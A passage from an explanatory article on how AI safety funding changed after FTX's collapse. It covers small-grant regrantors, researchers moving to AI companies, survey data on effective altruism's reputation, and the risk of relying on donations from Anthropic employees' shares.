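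But several people have built something close to the old regranting system. Manifund made 234 grants totaling about $6 million in 2025, an average of $26,000, compared with about $1.8 million for the 226 grants that Coefficient listed that year. Manifund can also pay within days. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, started making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026 and planned to increase them tenfold, to $4 million. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026 with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, expected to run four rounds a year and told its first applicants to expect a two-month wait. AISTOF, a fund with several donors, tries to fill funding gaps that cannot wait for a normal grant round.

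| | Small, quick grants | Share of all AI safety funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: Future Fund's AI regrants to June, and LTFF | $16M | 22% |
| 2026: Manifund, BlueDot and LTFF | $13M | 0.7% |
| 2026: the same, with Lightcone Commons and AISTOF | $43M | 2.4% |

(The 2022 row leaves out the regrants that the Future Fund approved after June. Not all the money in any row went to newcomers.)

There is about as much of this money as before, or more, so it has not "disappeared", but it is now a tiny part of a much larger field and is shared among many more applicants. The acceptance rate probably matters more to a student than the money's share of the field, but there seems to be no recent figure for it.

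It's also unclear whether the money would have lasted if FTX had survived. The regranting programme was a six-month trial, and the Future Fund might have judged it a failure. Coefficient says a shortage of staff limits it, and it now prefers big bets partly because it expects extremely powerful AI within a few years. A funder with that view has less reason to spend $25,000 to find out whether a student might become a good researcher by 2030. FTX's collapse explains the scarcity of quick grants in 2023 much better than it explains the situation in 2026.

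### From independent work to the laboratories

The claim that researchers who lost FTX money moved to AI companies has the weakest evidence, though it is the easiest to believe. Kettnaker, Elizabeth and the other people whose next steps are on record did not join AI companies. Anthropic may have hired some researchers who had LTFF grants, but there is no sign that they had lost FTX money. Nobody has published a count of researchers who moved, with dates and reasons.

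Coefficient's efforts to reverse the flow of people to AI companies are indirect evidence that those companies have attracted many of the people it wants. In 2026 it started Project Tailwind to find founders for ambitious safety projects, and it thinks many of the best candidates work at leading AI companies. It also encourages its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries so that they can compete for staff.

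But the companies would have attracted them anyway. ChatGPT's release turned AI laboratories into some of the fastest-growing employers in the world, and they had computing power and unreleased models that no grant could buy. Even a generous regrantor could not have matched the shares an Anthropic employee could earn, as the company's valuation rose from $183 billion in its last funding round before January 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November 2026.

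A surviving FTX would also have pushed people both toward AI companies and toward independent research, though it had invested far more in Anthropic than it ever gave to independent researchers. Its collapse may have led some researchers to take salaried jobs sooner, in early 2023, because they had just lost their grants and would otherwise have had to work unpaid. That would have been a one-off effect on perhaps a few dozen people. The Future Fund published the names of many of its AI grantees, so somebody could check by looking up where they worked a year later.

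Research outside the companies has changed too. Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Researchers who don't want to work for an AI company can now apply to well-funded non-profits that were much smaller or did not exist in 2022. So any decline has been in the number of people working alone on personal grants, many of whom may prefer a salaried job with colleagues.

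### Distance from effective altruism

Surveys provide better evidence for this claim, though only about effective altruists in general. Rethink Priorities found in December 2022 that the crisis had reduced people's satisfaction with the movement by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, though average satisfaction was still positive. About half of respondents had new concerns about the movement's central organisations, leaders or norms.

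In a follow-up survey of 398 people a year later, 31% had stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas, and only 4% had stopped working on such projects altogether. This suggests that people dropped the name much more readily than the work. The 4% figure is probably too low, however, because people who have left a movement are unlikely to fill in its survey. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important one, fewer than named the movement's choice of causes or its leadership.

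Pledge and donor numbers look worse than the survey responses. In 2023, new pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to charity, were about 70% lower than in the previous year. By September, EA Funds had about 20% fewer monthly donors than a year earlier. The drop in donors bears directly on AI safety because LTFF is one of the EA Funds.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that participation fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20% to 25% in 2025 without higher spending. The organisation's *CEA is growing again* gives a figure of 58,000 people in 2025, up from 47,000. It was measuring its own programmes and had redesigned several to reach more people, so the figures are an imperfect measure of reputation. Still, they are hard to reconcile with permanent damage on the scale some people feared in 2023.

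None of these numbers measures what happened to AI safety. The surveys did not cover whether anyone had left the field, or whether government officials were less willing to meet a safety group because of its connection with Bankman-Fried. Charitable pledges could also fall while many new researchers were entering the field. That seems to have happened in early 2023, when pledges were collapsing but applications to LTFF were still rising.

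The most visible change among organisations was Open Philanthropy's new name in November 2025. It said it now worked with many donors and wanted to distinguish itself from Good Ventures. That is plausible, since it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health in a few years. Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, have also distanced themselves from effective altruism. Yet Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

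AI safety would probably have grown apart from effective altruism even without the scandal. After ChatGPT, the field needed to persuade legislators, security officials and ordinary engineers, most of whom had no interest in effective altruism or its other causes, such as shrimp welfare. The FTX collapse gave organisations an urgent reason to distance themselves from the movement in 2023, which many would otherwise have done more gradually. Of the four claims, this is the one in which the collapse had the largest effect, because new funding could replace the lost money but not undo the association with a fraud.

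### Anthropic's shares and FTX's

The field's largest prospective donors once again owe their wealth to one company. The value of the founders' pledge shows how quickly such wealth can change:

| Source of estimate | Anthropic's valuation | Value of the founders' 80% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune (2026), January | $183 billion | about $21 billion |
| Transformer, March | $380 billion | about $38 billion |
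| Pollard, November | $1.5 trillion | $112 billion |

The $90 billion came from investors valuing the company more highly over those ten months, not from donations or earnings in the ordinary sense. Investors could lower that valuation again.

The exposure also extends beyond Anthropic's staff. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. If Anthropic's shares crashed, the new donors and the field's biggest existing funder could become poorer at the same time. A crash would probably also reduce the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, because investors who lost faith in one AI company would presumably doubt its rival. The bulletin's list of funders is therefore less varied than it looks, since so many of them depend on the value of AI companies.

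Coefficient is already helping organisations grow in anticipation of the new money. This is similar to spring 2022, when research groups were promised growth.

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens and has written about the expected donations, pointed out to Transformer that Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so a charity would not have to return their gifts even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Anthropic also has a real product with revenue. FTX's grantees lost future payments and had to worry about returning past ones, whereas charities funded by Anthropic's employees would normally lose only future payments in a collapse.

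Donors can also protect those future payments, which the Future Fund could not do because it did not have the money. Suppose an employee has $10 million of shares and plans to give away a tenth of them each year. If the price falls by 70% before she starts, her annual gift falls from $1 million to $300,000. If she has first put half of the shares into a donor-advised fund that sold them for cash, she can still give $650,000. If thousands of employees made this decision separately, a sudden stop like the one in November 2022 would be much less likely. But most of them can't do this until the restrictions on selling end in spring.

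Pollard quotes no AI safety group on the subject, but Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told him that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Good Ventures stopped supporting Meyer Shorb's own field in 2024, which gave him a second reason to draw that lesson.

The strongest reason for concern is that Anthropic, unlike FTX, is one of the companies that AI safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. Its safety policy recommends that independent bodies review its claims and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy and now works at Anthropic, has acknowledged that its employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profit that might conduct these reviews.

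Critics expect donors from the industry to favour groups that don't threaten it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. She is a disappointed applicant, and Coefficient turns down many groups. But donors can be biased without intending to be. Someone who has spent years at a company because she thinks its approach to safety is right will naturally prefer research that shares its assumptions.

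METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, which it can afford to do as long as other funders support it. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from their employees when Transformer checked. If Anthropic's staff become the field's main donors, a group that wants to criticise the company without taking its employees' money may have few funders to turn to except Coefficient, whose donors were among Anthropic's first investors.
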